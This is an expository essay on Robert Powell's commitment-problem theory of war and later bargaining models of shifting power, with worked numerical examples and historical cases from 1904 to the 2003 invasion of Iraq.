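# Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" and the theory of shifting power

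## The puzzle of costly war and Powell's early models

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, published in *International Organization* in 2006, the political scientist Robert Powell argued that two rational states can go to war even when each knows the other's strength and aims. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain once it has the power to demand a better one, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Powell argued that, roughly, war follows when power shifts by more than fighting would destroy.

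Powell's argument belongs to a body of theory that treats war as a failure of bargaining, whereas an older view holds that states fight because victory is worth more to the winner than it costs. According to an essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, IGCC (2025), war costs both sides so much that there must be some bargain both would prefer to fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to include why the two sides failed to reach that bargain.

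### The bargaining range

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. State 1 would win a war with probability p and state 2 with probability 1 − p. The winner takes everything, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of the value. State 1 can therefore expect p(1 − d) from war, and state 2 can expect (1 − p)(1 − d).

If x is state 1's share in a peaceful division, state 1 gains by settling when x is more than p(1 − d). State 2 gains when its own share, 1 − x, is more than (1 − p)(1 − d), which means x is less than p(1 − d) + d. Both states do better with any division between those two limits than with war. For example, if p is 0.4 and d is 0.2, war is worth 0.32 to state 1 and 0.48 to state 2, and any division that gives state 1 between 0.32 and 0.52 is better for both than fighting.

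Theorists call this set of divisions the bargaining range. Its width is d, the value that war would destroy, regardless of p. A stronger state 1 can insist on a larger share, but this shifts the range without closing it. The inefficiency puzzle is why states fight anyway, when some peaceful division would leave both better off.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the puzzle to test accounts of war between rational states and found that several familiar ones failed. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not why it would attack when a settlement would involve smaller losses. A state may also expect to gain more from war than it loses, but this does not explain why it fights, because it may expect to do even better by settling. Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even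 if the states estimate it differently; that leaders do not prefer to gamble with what is at stake; and that the stakes can be split finely enough for some division to fall inside the range of settlements both states prefer to war.

### Fearon's three answers

Fearon accepted three explanations as logically sound. Most of the later modelling has focused on one of them, the informational problem. A state knows things about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not, and it has a reason to misrepresent them because a state that looks stronger gets better terms. Talking alone therefore does not solve the problem. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better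 idea of its own army's quality, but it could hardly share what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

Bargaining could also fail because the stakes are indivisible, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon doubted this happens often, since states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. Powell later argued that such cases are really commitment problems.

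In a commitment problem, both sides prefer some agreement to war, but at least one of them would have a reason to break it and nobody can hold it to its word. Fearon described three situations of this sort:

- In pre-emptive war, the advantage of striking first is so large that neither state can trust the other to forgo it.
- In preventive war, a declining state attacks because its rival cannot promise to keep its demands modest after it has grown stronger.
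- In disputes over strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights, a state may refuse even a limited concession because the land would strengthen its rival, which cannot promise not to come back for more.

### Powell's models of the 1990s

Powell first explained war as a result of incomplete information. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996), two states take turns proposing divisions of a territory, and either can attack instead of answering an offer. If each knows the other's costs of fighting, they never fight, however unequal they are. At most one of them can prefer war to the existing division, and the other offers it just enough to prevent an attack. War becomes possible only when the state making the offer does not know how much is enough. A generous offer is safer but leaves that state with less, so its best choice is often to offer somewhat less and accept some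 risk of war. That risk is zero when the existing division of territory roughly matches the distribution of power, and it generally grows as the two diverge.

Powell named the fixed distribution of power as a significant limitation of that model. Three years later, *In the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1999) let the distribution change. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) restates the new model compactly. State 2, the declining state, opens each period by either attacking or proposing a division. State 1, the rising state, can accept the proposal, attack, or reject the proposal and keep the existing division for another period. A war ends the game. The winner holds all the territory from then on, and the states bear costs of c₁ and c₂ per period, measured as shares of one period's benefits. These costs replace the fraction d in the example above. State 1's chance of winning rises by Δ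 in each of T periods and then stays constant.

Suppose both states know all of this. State 2 can compare what it would get by fighting now, when state 1's chance of winning is p, with the most it could get by waiting. Fighting gives state 2 1 − p − c₂ per period, for a total value of (1 − p − c₂)/(1 − δ). The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to next period's benefits relative to this period's.

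If state 2 waits, the best it can do this period is to enjoy the whole territory, which is worth 1. From the next period on, state 1 could secure p + Δ − c₁ per period by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and state 2 can have at most what is left over. State 2 therefore prefers to fight now if

(1 − p − c₂)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ − c₁)]/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δΔ > (1 − δ)p + c₂ + δc₁.

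When the states are patient (δ is close to 1), the term in p almost vanishes and the condition becomes Δ > c₁ + c₂. War is then certain if the shift in power in a single period exceeds the two states' combined costs of war.

Suppose state 1's chance of winning is 0.3 now and 0.6 in the next period, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. If they fight now, state 2 can expect 0.6 per period and state 1 only 0.2, so state 1 would be willing to promise to accept 0.4 or a little less forever. But in the next period state 1 could get 0.5 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.4, and state 2 can foresee this. State 1 can offer at most everything in the current period, which is not enough to offset state 2's permanent drop from 0.6 to 0.5 if the discount factor δ is above 0.8. If the shift were 0.1 instead of 0.3, state 2 could hope for as much as 0.7 by waiting and would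 no longer have this reason to fight.

State 2 may fight even if it does not expect an attack. Fearon had made this point about his own simpler version of the model, in which the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example was 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pressed Austria harder in the Balkans, and no Russian promise to hold back would have been enforceable. Fearon thought this worry made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

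In 1999, Powell treated war without uncertainty as something of a side result. His main interest was in what happens when the declining state does not know how costly the rising state would find a war, which is again an informational problem. He also doubted that the side result explained many actual wars, suggesting that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to meet the threshold. He granted, however, that it is extremely hard to find plausible values for the quantities in such a simple model. His doubt seems reasonable, because in the example just given state 1's chance of winning has to jump by more than 20 percentage points between one round of bargaining and the next, and few economies outgrow a neighbour's fast enough to cause that.

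### Why Powell looked beyond private information

By 2006 Powell had come to think that formal work on war, including his own, relied too heavily on uncertainty. He still regarded informational problems as common and important, but he objected that most models started from a situation in which fully informed states would never fight, then added private information to produce a war. Such models cannot represent a war with any other cause.

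Models based on private information explain long wars badly. If states fight because they misjudge each other, they should learn from the fighting and then settle. Wars between states mostly fit this pattern. The 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only six went on for five years or more. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell adopted an argument that Fearon had made about such conflicts, with Sri Lanka as an example. After a few years, the government and rebels generally have a good idea of each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve, so it is hard to believe that each fights on because of some private reason for optimism. The figures on duration don't directly measure what the fighters know, but the argument is plausible, and anyone who explains a ten-year insurgency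 by private information alone has to show why it is wrong.

Powell's other case was Britain before the Second World War, which he had already analyzed in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (1996). In that paper's model, a declining state does not know what a rising state wants. The declining state would rather satisfy the rising state than fight if its aims are limited, but if they are unlimited, it would rather fight as early as possible, because it is getting weaker. Standing firm early lets it fight from a stronger position but raises the chance of an unnecessary war. In equilibrium the declining state generally makes a series of concessions, much as Britain did in the 1930s.

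Ten years later Powell kept the uncertainty but gave it a smaller role. He first drew out an awkward implication of the standard informational models. In the one-period example, if state 1 prefers war to the existing division, state 2 can buy it off with exactly what state 1 expects from war, p(1 − d). That leaves state 2 with 1 − p(1 − d), which exceeds its own expected payoff from war by d. So a state that knows what its adversary requires prefers to concede it, however much that is. This would mean that Britain fought in 1939 because it was unsure what would satisfy Hitler and offered too little.

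The record suggests instead that Britain fought as its uncertainty shrank. In 1938, after the annexation of Austria, the senior official at the Foreign Office, Alexander Cadogan, still thought it an open question whether Germany would go on expanding eastwards. Germany's occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 made the British government increasingly sure that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the Prime Minister that if Hitler was really after territory in eastern Europe, he could see no means of satisfying him. The 1996 article had left room for this, because a declining Britain facing unlimited aims would prefer to fight even if it knew exactly what those aims were. In 2006, Powell still thought uncertainty could explain the concessions and the delay, but it no longer seemed to him to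 be the reason there was a war at all.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, dispute that British leaders were uncertain. They argue that these leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. By 1936, in their account, the British believed that the balance had already shifted towards Germany and that rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade, so they appeased in order to buy time. The expected shift is therefore the opposite of the one in Powell's 1996 model, where Britain is declining and has reason to fight soon if it is going to fight at all. Because the British expected to catch up, they had good reason to wait.

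Powell devoted part of an appendix to Hitler's side of the matter. Britain may have been certain by 1939 while Germany was not, and Hitler may have invaded Poland because he expected Britain to back down again. Considerable evidence supports this. On 22 August 1939 Hitler told his commanders that the West would probably not intervene. Three days later he ordered the attack on Poland but cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with the Poles and that Italy was not ready to fight. He told Göring that he wanted to see whether he could still keep Britain out. On the eve of the invasion his army chief of staff noted that Hitler expected Britain and France not to strike.

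Powell conceded that the evidence from before the summer of 1940 fits both accounts. Hitler may have been willing to fight Britain if he had to, or he may have been gambling that he would not have to. Powell even doubted that Hitler would have forced the crisis over Poland in 1939 had he known that Britain would stand firm, since Hitler did not expect his armaments to be ready until 1943 or 1944, but he saw this as a question of timing. He rested his case on the summer of 1940, when Britain plainly refused to come to terms and Germany launched an air offensive and prepared an invasion. On this reading, Hitler attacked because Britain was standing firm, not because he was unsure whether it would.

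This is good evidence about Hitler in July 1940, but weaker evidence about him a year earlier. By July 1940, France had fallen and Hitler described Britain's military situation as hopeless. A leader willing to attack Britain in those circumstances might still have avoided a war that he knew in advance would include Britain. Powell acknowledged that any claim about what fully informed governments would have done is a counterfactual judgement.

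Because real cases mix the two kinds of problem, Powell proposed to separate them in theory. He would assume complete information, meaning that each side knows the other's strength, costs and aims, and look for the conditions under which states still fight.

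## The 2006 article: one condition behind several kinds of war

Powell had already found such a condition in his 2004 article, *The Inefficient Use of Power*, by comparing models of different conflicts. In one, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite and a poor majority compete for control of a state, and a coup is worthwhile for the rich only in bad times, such as a recession. If a recession comes while the poor are in power, the poor would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes. But they cannot set taxes below zero, so one period of low taxes is not enough, and they would have to keep taxes low in later periods too. By then the recession will probably be over, the rich will no longer be able to threaten a coup, and the poor will have no reason to keep their promise. The rich foresee this and launch the coup during the recession.

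Fearon's model of long civil wars works in much the same way. Rebels can fight only when the government is temporarily weak. The government is willing to promise them years of regional control, but it will probably regain its strength soon and take that control back, so the rebels fight. In a model by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo, a party that seldom wins elections entrenches its policies behind rigid procedures when it takes office. The procedures make the policies work less well, but without them the other party, which will probably return to office soon, would overturn the policies. Powell added the preventive war in his 1999 model to these cases.

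In all these models, two sides divide benefits that arrive in every period, and neither can commit to a future division. Either side can use some form of power to lock in a share, but this destroys part of the total, and the share it can lock in changes over time. The side that is temporarily weak has to give the other enough to keep it from doing this. That takes more than one period's benefits, and the weak side will probably become strong enough to stop before it has handed over the full amount.

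Powell measured each side's power by its minmax payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other side does. In the models of war, this is what it can expect from fighting. He proved his theorem for stochastic games, in which the players' situation can change from one period to the next through chance and their own actions. The bargaining surplus is the total to be divided minus the sum of the players' minmax payoffs. Powell's condition holds at a given point if one player's minmax payoff is about to rise by more than this surplus. If the condition holds somewhere on every efficient path, meaning every course of events in which the players waste nothing, then no equilibrium of the game is efficient.

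This result is stronger than showing that fighting can be an equilibrium, because when Powell's condition holds on every efficient path, the game has no efficient equilibrium. Many games with complete information have one equilibrium in which the players fight and another in which they share peacefully, and such games do not explain why the players would end up in the worse one.

The condition never holds in a repeated game, where the players face the same situation in every period. Their minmax payoffs don't change, so no shift can exceed the surplus. Patient players can then always sustain an efficient arrangement, a standard result known as the folk theorem.

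The condition is sufficient but not necessary for conflict, so Powell had to check that it captured the cause of conflict in these models. He compared it with the exact requirement for conflict in each. The two were identical in Fearon's model of civil war and, for very patient states, in Powell's own model of preventive war. They differed in the other models because of side assumptions, such as Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that taxation wastes some income.

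### Deriving the condition

In 2006, Powell modeled two states that divide benefits worth 1 in every period. With a discount factor of δ, the whole stream of benefits is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). M₁(t) and M₂(t) are the states' minmax payoffs in period t. State 1 is weak now but will be stronger in the next period, when it could get M₁(t + 1) by fighting.

To avoid war now, state 1 has to offer state 2 at least M₂(t). It can hand over everything in the current period, which is worth 1. For the future, it can credibly promise only what is left after it has taken M₁(t + 1) for itself, because it would never accept less than it could get by fighting. The most it can offer is therefore

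1 + δ[B − M₁(t + 1)].

State 2 fights if M₂(t) is larger than this. Since B equals 1 + δB (this period's benefits plus the discounted value of the rest), state 2 fights if

M₂(t) + δM₁(t + 1) > B.

The left side adds what state 2 can insist on today to what state 1 will be able to insist on tomorrow. If the sum is more than there is to divide, no peaceful division can satisfy both. Subtracting M₁(t) and M₂(t) from both sides gives the inefficiency condition in Powell's form:

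δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side now measures how much stronger state 1 becomes from one period to the next, and the right side is the bargaining surplus.

For preventive war, suppose that state 1's chance of winning rises once, from p to p + Δ, and then stays there. War destroys a fraction d of the benefits in every period. The states' payoffs from fighting now are p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) and (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ), so the surplus is d/(1 − δ). When the states are very patient, the condition becomes

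Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose that p is 0.3, d is 0.2 and δ is 0.95, which makes the stream of benefits worth 20. If the states fight now, state 2 can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 and state 1 can expect 4.8, so war would destroy 4. If Δ is 0.4, state 1 could get 11.2 by fighting one period later. Peace would then give state 2 at most 1 + 0.95 × (20 − 11.2) = 9.36, which is less than the 11.2 it expects from fighting now, so it fights. A division worth 13 to state 2 and 7 to state 1 would have been better for both, but state 1 could not have committed to it.

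If Δ is only 0.1, state 1 could get 6.4 by fighting in the next period. The most that peace can give state 2 rises to 13.92, above the 11.2 it expects from war, so the condition fails. With these values of p, d and δ, the condition holds once Δ exceeds about 0.28.

### The advantage of striking first

A pre-emptive war can happen without any change in either state's underlying strength. Suppose state 1 wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if state 2 does. State 1 will then attack unless it gets at least (p + f)(1 − d), and state 2 will attack unless it gets at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). These demands add up to more than the whole if 2f(1 − d) > d. For example, if p is 0.5, f is 0.15 and d is 0.2, each state can expect 0.52 from attacking first, and no division gives both that much.

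Some settlements would still be better for both states than war, because only one of them can strike first. If state 1 strikes first, it can expect 0.52 and state 2 can expect 0.28. Both would do better by dividing the territory 0.6 to 0.4. But they cannot rely on that agreement, because state 2 could get 0.52 instead of 0.4 by breaking it and attacking first.

Powell treated the decision to negotiate as a shift in power. If state 2 bargains when it could have attacked, it lets state 1 attack first, which raises state 1's chance of winning by 2f, from p − f to p + f. Substituting 2f for Δ in the condition for preventive war gives 2f(1 − d) > d, the same threshold as before. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe the mechanism as strategically equivalent to the usual explanation of preventive war. It also makes a sudden shift easier to imagine, because a state can lose the chance to strike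 first in a day, while economic growth usually changes the balance of power over years.

### Territory that brings power

States also bargain over territory that is itself a source of power. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, showed that the fear that conceding such territory will lead to further demands usually need not cause war.

In Fearon's model, state 1 announces a new division of territory in each period, and state 2 either accepts it or fights. If they fight, the odds of winning depend on how much territory state 1 held in the previous period, because it has not yet had time to turn its latest gain into military strength. Fearon found that the states never fight if the odds change continuously with territory, so that a small enough concession has only a small effect on power. State 1 can always find a demand that leaves state 2 no worse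 off accepting than fighting. Because both sides lose something by fighting, state 1 prefers making that demand to provoking a war with a larger one, and it can do the same in the next period.

The prospect of further demands does make state 2 less willing to concede. Suppose δ is 0.95 and war would impose a one-time cost of 2 on state 2, twice what the whole territory yields in one period. If territory had no effect on power, and the existing division matched the states' chances of winning, state 1 could take 10 per cent of the territory at once but nothing after that. If each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, state 1 can take only 0.5 per cent per period, but it can keep doing so until it holds all of the territory.

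If the odds of winning in the model respond only weakly to changes in territory when the states are about equal, the concessions generally lead to a stable balance. If the odds respond strongly, the state that starts out larger generally absorbs all or nearly all of the other without a war.

War becomes possible again if power jumps at some point, for example when state 1 gains a foothold across a river. Even the smallest concession beyond the river then causes a substantial loss of power. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can lead to war if the states are patient enough and state 1 would rather fight than stop at the river. Powell pointed out that this would matter a great deal if it held generally, since rivers and mountain ranges are common. But he traced the result partly to Fearon's assumption that the cost of war is incurred only once. For very patient states, a one-time cost is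 negligible next to an endless stream of benefits.

Powell assumed instead that war destroys a fraction d of all the benefits. The jump in power required for war then depends on which state has the bargaining power, meaning that it makes offers the other must either accept or fight over. If the state that is losing ground makes the offers, it keeps the whole bargaining surplus, which partly offsets its loss of power. War is then certain for patient states only if the jump is larger than d/(1 − d), the threshold that the inefficiency condition gives. If d is 0.2, crossing the river would have to raise the other side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

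If the rising state makes the offers, it takes the surplus and leaves its opponent with only what the opponent could get by fighting. A shift of any size can then lead to war, even one too small to meet the condition. Powell put this result in an appendix. In his model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers, so a large shift is needed.

Powell was surprised that the condition applied to strategic territory. In his model of preventive war, the power shift is exogenous, meaning it comes from outside the bargaining, for example from economic growth. When states bargain over strategic territory, the shift is endogenous, because their own agreement produces it.

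### Indivisible stakes

By 2006, several scholars were giving indivisible stakes more weight as a cause of war than Fearon had. Some argued that people see sacred places as impossible to share, or that a territory comes to seem indivisible as a dispute drags on. Powell replied that even when the two sides cannot divide what they both want, there is still a bargain that both prefer to war.

Suppose that two states dispute a territory that cannot be divided. War would give it to state 1 with probability p and to state 2 otherwise, and would destroy a fraction d of its value. The states could instead draw lots with the same odds and destroy nothing. If the territory is worth 1, p is 0.3 and d is 0.2, drawing lots raises state 1's expected payoff from 0.24 to 0.3 and state 2's from 0.56 to 0.7. Leaders who enjoy risk would also prefer the draw, because it offers them the same gamble as war without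 the destruction.

The loser of the draw gets nothing but still has an army, so it may prefer its chances in a war to honouring the result. Powell compared this to a contract dispute. Both parties may prefer arbitration to an expensive court case, but arbitration is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway.

Powell concluded that there are broadly two rationalist explanations for war, informational problems and commitment problems, rather than Fearon's three. A 2023 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture still lists indivisible goods as a separate cause, alongside uncertainty and shifting power.

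Powell's reasoning about the lottery is convincing, but it connects indivisible stakes to his other cases only loosely. It involves no shift in the distribution of power, and he did not derive it from the inefficiency condition. The inability to commit is nearly all that indivisible stakes share with the other cases, and Powell had warned that "commitment problem" would be just a catch-all label if the cases had nothing else in common.

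### Domestic rivals and the cost of deterrence

Powell also described a war that state 1 would not fight if it were a single actor. The faction in power keeps most of the state's resources but must leave the opposition enough to prevent a rebellion. The faction in power may choose to fight if winning would improve its chances of keeping power, even though a settlement would leave the state as a whole better off.

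Suppose that state 1 would win a war with probability 0.8, that war destroys a tenth of the benefits, and that whichever faction governs keeps 80 per cent of what the state has. The governing faction has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power under peace and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. State 2 would concede up to 0.82 to avoid war, which is more than the 0.72 that state 1 as a whole expects from fighting. But the governing faction expects about 0.53 from war and only 0.41 from the best available settlement. The opposition would gain by promising the governing faction a larger share in return for peace, but it cannot commit to keeping that promise once in power. The inefficiency condition applies only roughly here, because the model has more than two players and only one period. The cause of war is still that peace would shift power, in this case from the government to the opposition.

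The article's remaining mechanism is the cost of deterrence rather than shifting power. Many bargaining models include the cost of fighting but not the cost of the armies that deter an attack. If deterrence is expensive, a state may prefer to fight once in the hope of eliminating its rival and ending that expense. Powell found that, when two states are very patient, at least one prefers war if it would destroy a smaller fraction of their combined resources than they spend on deterrence in each period. For example, at least one would prefer war if they spent 25 per cent of those resources on their armies in every period and war would destroy 20 per cent. If the side that arms for an attack has an advantage, war is attractive even when deterrence takes a smaller fraction than war would destroy.

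Powell's example was a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that paying for it indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, the United States would have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the most favourable moment. He ultimately rejected preventive war. The letter shows that he took the cost of deterrence seriously as a reason to fight, but it does not separate that reason from the ordinary preventive motive, which the United States also had because the Soviet Union was expected to acquire a large nuclear force.

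## Later models: when shifting power does and does not lead to war

In Powell's models, a war ends when one side eliminates the other, but most wars between states end in a settlement while both sides can still fight. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) counted 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991, and 67 of them ended this way.

These settlements pose a problem for Powell's theory. If two states fight because they cannot commit to a bargain, something has to change before they can commit to one later. Otherwise, the inability to commit probably did not cause the war. The political scientist Erik Gartzke had even argued that any rationalist explanation of war therefore needs private information.

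### How fighting can make peace possible

Leventoğlu and Slantchev kept complete information but modeled war as a sequence of battles. Two states each have resources and dispute a prize. In each period they can agree to redistribute everything they hold, and then each decides whether to attack. If neither does, the game ends in peace. A battle uses up some of both sides' resources and may make one side collapse, and the other then takes all that is left. If only one state attacks, it runs no risk of collapsing in that battle.

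In their example, the prize is worth 12 and each state starts with 30, so 72 is at stake. Each side loses 1 in every battle, and each battle has an 18 per cent chance of ending the war. If neither state collapses, they fight twelve battles and make peace in the thirteenth period with 48 left between them.

They cannot settle one period earlier, in period 12, because a surprise attack is still worth more than peace. An equal division of what remains gives each state 25. An attack has an 18 per cent chance of taking everything, and a state whose attack fails can still make peace in the next period, so attacking is worth about 28.3 on average. In period 13, an equal division gives each state 24. A state that attacks then and fails faces six more battles, because the next chance of peace comes only in period 20. This makes the attack worth slightly less than 24, so both states keep the peace.

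The states could make peace as early as period 6 if each believed the other would answer a surprise attack by fighting to the finish. But both know that after such an attack they would rather settle at the next opportunity, so the threat is not credible. The prospect of an early peace therefore prolongs the war. Fighting eventually solves the problem by destroying resources, which leaves each state with less to gain from a surprise attack. By then the states have spent 24 on a prize worth 12, and each would have been better off conceding the prize at the start and keeping its 30.

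Leventoğlu and Slantchev concluded that large, rapid shifts in power are not sufficient for war, but they disagree with Powell less than this suggests. In the first five periods of their example, even a credible threat to fight to the finish would not prevent a battle, and the condition they use to show this is a version of Powell's. They mainly add an explanation of how the war can stop.

That account fits some wars better than others. In the example, the chance that both states survive twelve battles is only about 9 per cent, so most such wars would end in outright victory, unlike most of the wars they counted. These odds depend on the numbers chosen for the example. A more serious limit is that the shift in power in their model comes from surprise attack. Destroying resources makes a surprise attack less profitable, but it does not necessarily stop a state with a faster-growing economy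 from overtaking its rival after the war.

### Bargaining over power itself

In Powell's model of preventive war, state 1 grows stronger whatever the two states agree. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why state 1 would not give up some of its future power to avoid being attacked while it is weak. In his two-period model, the states divide both a territory and the resources, such as weapons, that determine who would win a war in the next period. He proved that under these conditions the states never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been.

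The earlier example of preventive war shows why state 1 would agree to this. State 1's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, so state 2 attacked, leaving state 1 with an expected payoff of 4.8. Suppose state 1 instead gives up enough weapons that its chance rises only to 0.55. Peace can now give state 2 as much as 11.64, which is more than the 11.2 it expects from war. State 1 gets at least 8.36, well above the 4.8 it expects from war.

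Powell's theorem is still true, because it guarantees conflict only if the inefficiency condition holds somewhere on every efficient path. If state 1 can limit its own rise without waste, there is an efficient path on which the condition never holds. But to explain a preventive war, we now also have to explain why the rising state did not limit its power.

States have often made bargains of this kind. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets, and the United States scrapped battleships it was still building. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, the partition of Poland in 1772 gave Austria territory to compensate for its loss of relative power. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is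 more common than the record of negotiations suggests, since a state that expects arming to provoke an attack may simply not arm. This is plausible, but such unrecorded restraint makes the frequency of these bargains hard to measure.

Chadefaux also described several ways war can still occur. Some sources of power, such as morale and training, are hard to hand over, although he thinks this matters less than it seems because they are of little use without soldiers and weapons. Others come in large steps. A state about to build its first nuclear weapon may be unable to give up just enough power, because it must either keep the weapon and alarm its rival or give it up and become the vulnerable side.

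A more general difficulty is that money and territory are valuable in themselves as well as sources of power. China, for example, might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Fearon had found that states need not fight over territory that brings power, but he assumed that they were equally patient. Chadefaux showed that war can occur if the declining state cares more about the future than the rising state. The declining state then demands a large share now to protect its later position, and the rising state, which cares mostly about the present, refuses.

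A state that disarms to satisfy one neighbour also becomes weaker against all the others. If it has many rivals, fighting one of them may do it less harm than making concessions that the rest can exploit. Domestic politics can also make disarming harder. In 1930 a would-be assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval treaty that many in the army and on the right considered treason. Even a leader who disarms willingly cannot guarantee that a successor will not rearm.

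Rearmament is a larger problem in practice than in the model, where the game ends after two periods and state 1 has no time to rebuild what it gave up. Germany, for example, had to accept a demilitarized Rhineland in 1919 but sent troops back in 1936. Chadefaux sees the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 as an attempt to handle rearmament better. France and Germany put their coal and steel industries, both essential to war, under a joint authority that could not stop either country from rearming but could give the other early warning.

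### What a state can pay today

A rising state that keeps its power might still buy peace if it could pay enough at once. Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, describes its inability to do so as a kind of liquidity constraint.

In the chapter's model, the benefits to be divided vary from period to period, as they might with the economy. State 1 makes the offers. War destroys all of the current period's benefits and a fraction d of those that would follow. If V is the expected value of the later benefits, state 2 expects (1 − p)(1 − d)V from fighting now. If it waits one period, its chance of winning falls to 1 − p − Δ. To persuade it to wait, state 1 has to pay it

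[(1 − p) − δ(1 − p − Δ)](1 − d)V.

The states fight if state 1 would have to concede more than the current period's benefits. Suppose that benefits average 1 per period, δ is 0.95, p is 0.3 and d is 0.2. If power is not shifting, state 1 has to concede about 0.53, which it can usually do. If Δ is 0.05, the required concession rises to about 1.25. State 1 can concede that much in a good period, when there is 1.4 to divide, but not in an average one. War is therefore more likely in hard times, when state 1 has less to offer.

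In a footnote, Powell noted that access to capital markets or help from third parties, such as foreign aid, would ease the problem. In an average period of this example, state 1 could prevent war by borrowing 0.25. The lender would need some reason to expect repayment, and a state that cannot commit itself to a deal with its rival may also have trouble committing to repay a loan. But a state that hopes to borrow again has at least some incentive to repay.

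The same chapter gives a reason to doubt the whole mechanism. A state hit by an economic shock can spend a larger share of its remaining income on its army, so a large change in wealth may cause only a small change in power. Powell wanted further work on where sudden shifts in power come from and how states' own choices produce them.

### Hidden arms and the invasion of Iraq

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argued that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm rather than from economic growth. This makes such shifts easier to prevent. If a state's rival can see it arming and would respond with a preventive war, the state is better off not arming, so the shift doesn't happen and the two sides stay at peace.

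The threat works less well if the state can arm in secret and reveal its new power once it is too late to attack. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. It may even attack a state that is not arming, and Debs and Monteiro found that such a mistaken attack is more likely when preventive war is more effective.

A simple guessing game shows how this can happen. Suppose a strong state would lose 10 if a weak state armed successfully, and would lose 2 by attacking, which reliably prevents the arming. The attack is worthwhile if the chance that the weak state is arming is above 20 per cent. The strong state would never attack a state that never armed, so arming would then be safe, but it would always attack a state that always armed, which would make arming pointless. In equilibrium the weak state therefore arms 20 per cent of the time, and four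 out of five attacks hit a state that is not arming. If an attack worked only half the time, the weak state would arm 40 per cent of the time, and the proportion of mistaken attacks would fall to three in five.

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States was vastly stronger than Iraq and had only ambiguous evidence that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Investigators found no stockpiles of these weapons after the invasion. On this account, the decision to invade could still have been rational despite the mistake, because a policy of attacking only on conclusive evidence would have encouraged hostile states to arm in secret. But the mistake is also consistent with American leaders misreading the evidence, or exaggerating it because they wanted the war for other reasons.

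This brings uncertainty back into the explanation of preventive war. A state that has armed still cannot credibly promise not to use its new power, but when the shift in power comes from arming, this commitment problem leads to war only if the arming may be hidden. Powell's argument that war can occur without uncertainty therefore applies mainly to shifts that states do not choose, such as those caused by economic growth.

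### Slow but persistent shifts

In 1999, Powell doubted that growth shifts power fast enough to cause war. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that the shift may not have to be fast. He analyzed shifts that continue over any number of periods and derived a condition that implies war in more cases than earlier conditions did.

The reasoning behind the inefficiency condition extends naturally to longer shifts. Suppose that peace lasts for T periods. State 2 can receive at most everything during that time, and afterwards only what is left once state 1 has taken what it could then get by fighting. This is worth at most B − δᵀM₁(t + T) to state 2, where B is again the value of the whole stream of benefits. Lasting peace is therefore impossible if

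M₂(t) + δᵀM₁(t + T) > B.

When T is 1, this is the same as Powell's condition.

Suppose that p is 0.3, d is 0.2 and δ is 0.99, and that state 1's chance of winning rises by 0.05 in each of ten periods, to 0.8. State 2 can expect an average of 0.56 per period if it fights now. The one-period condition for war is far from met, because peace could give state 2 as much as 0.72 if only the first period's shift is counted. Over all ten periods, however, peace can give state 2 at most about 0.42, even if it takes everything until state 1 has finished growing. Waiting one period and then fighting would give state 2 at most 0.52, so it does best to attack at once.

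The one-period condition does not predict this war because it includes only what state 1 could get by fighting in the next period, 0.28 per period. State 1 has no reason to settle for that when it can wait and become much stronger. Any lasting peace from the next period on would be worth at least 0.58 to it.

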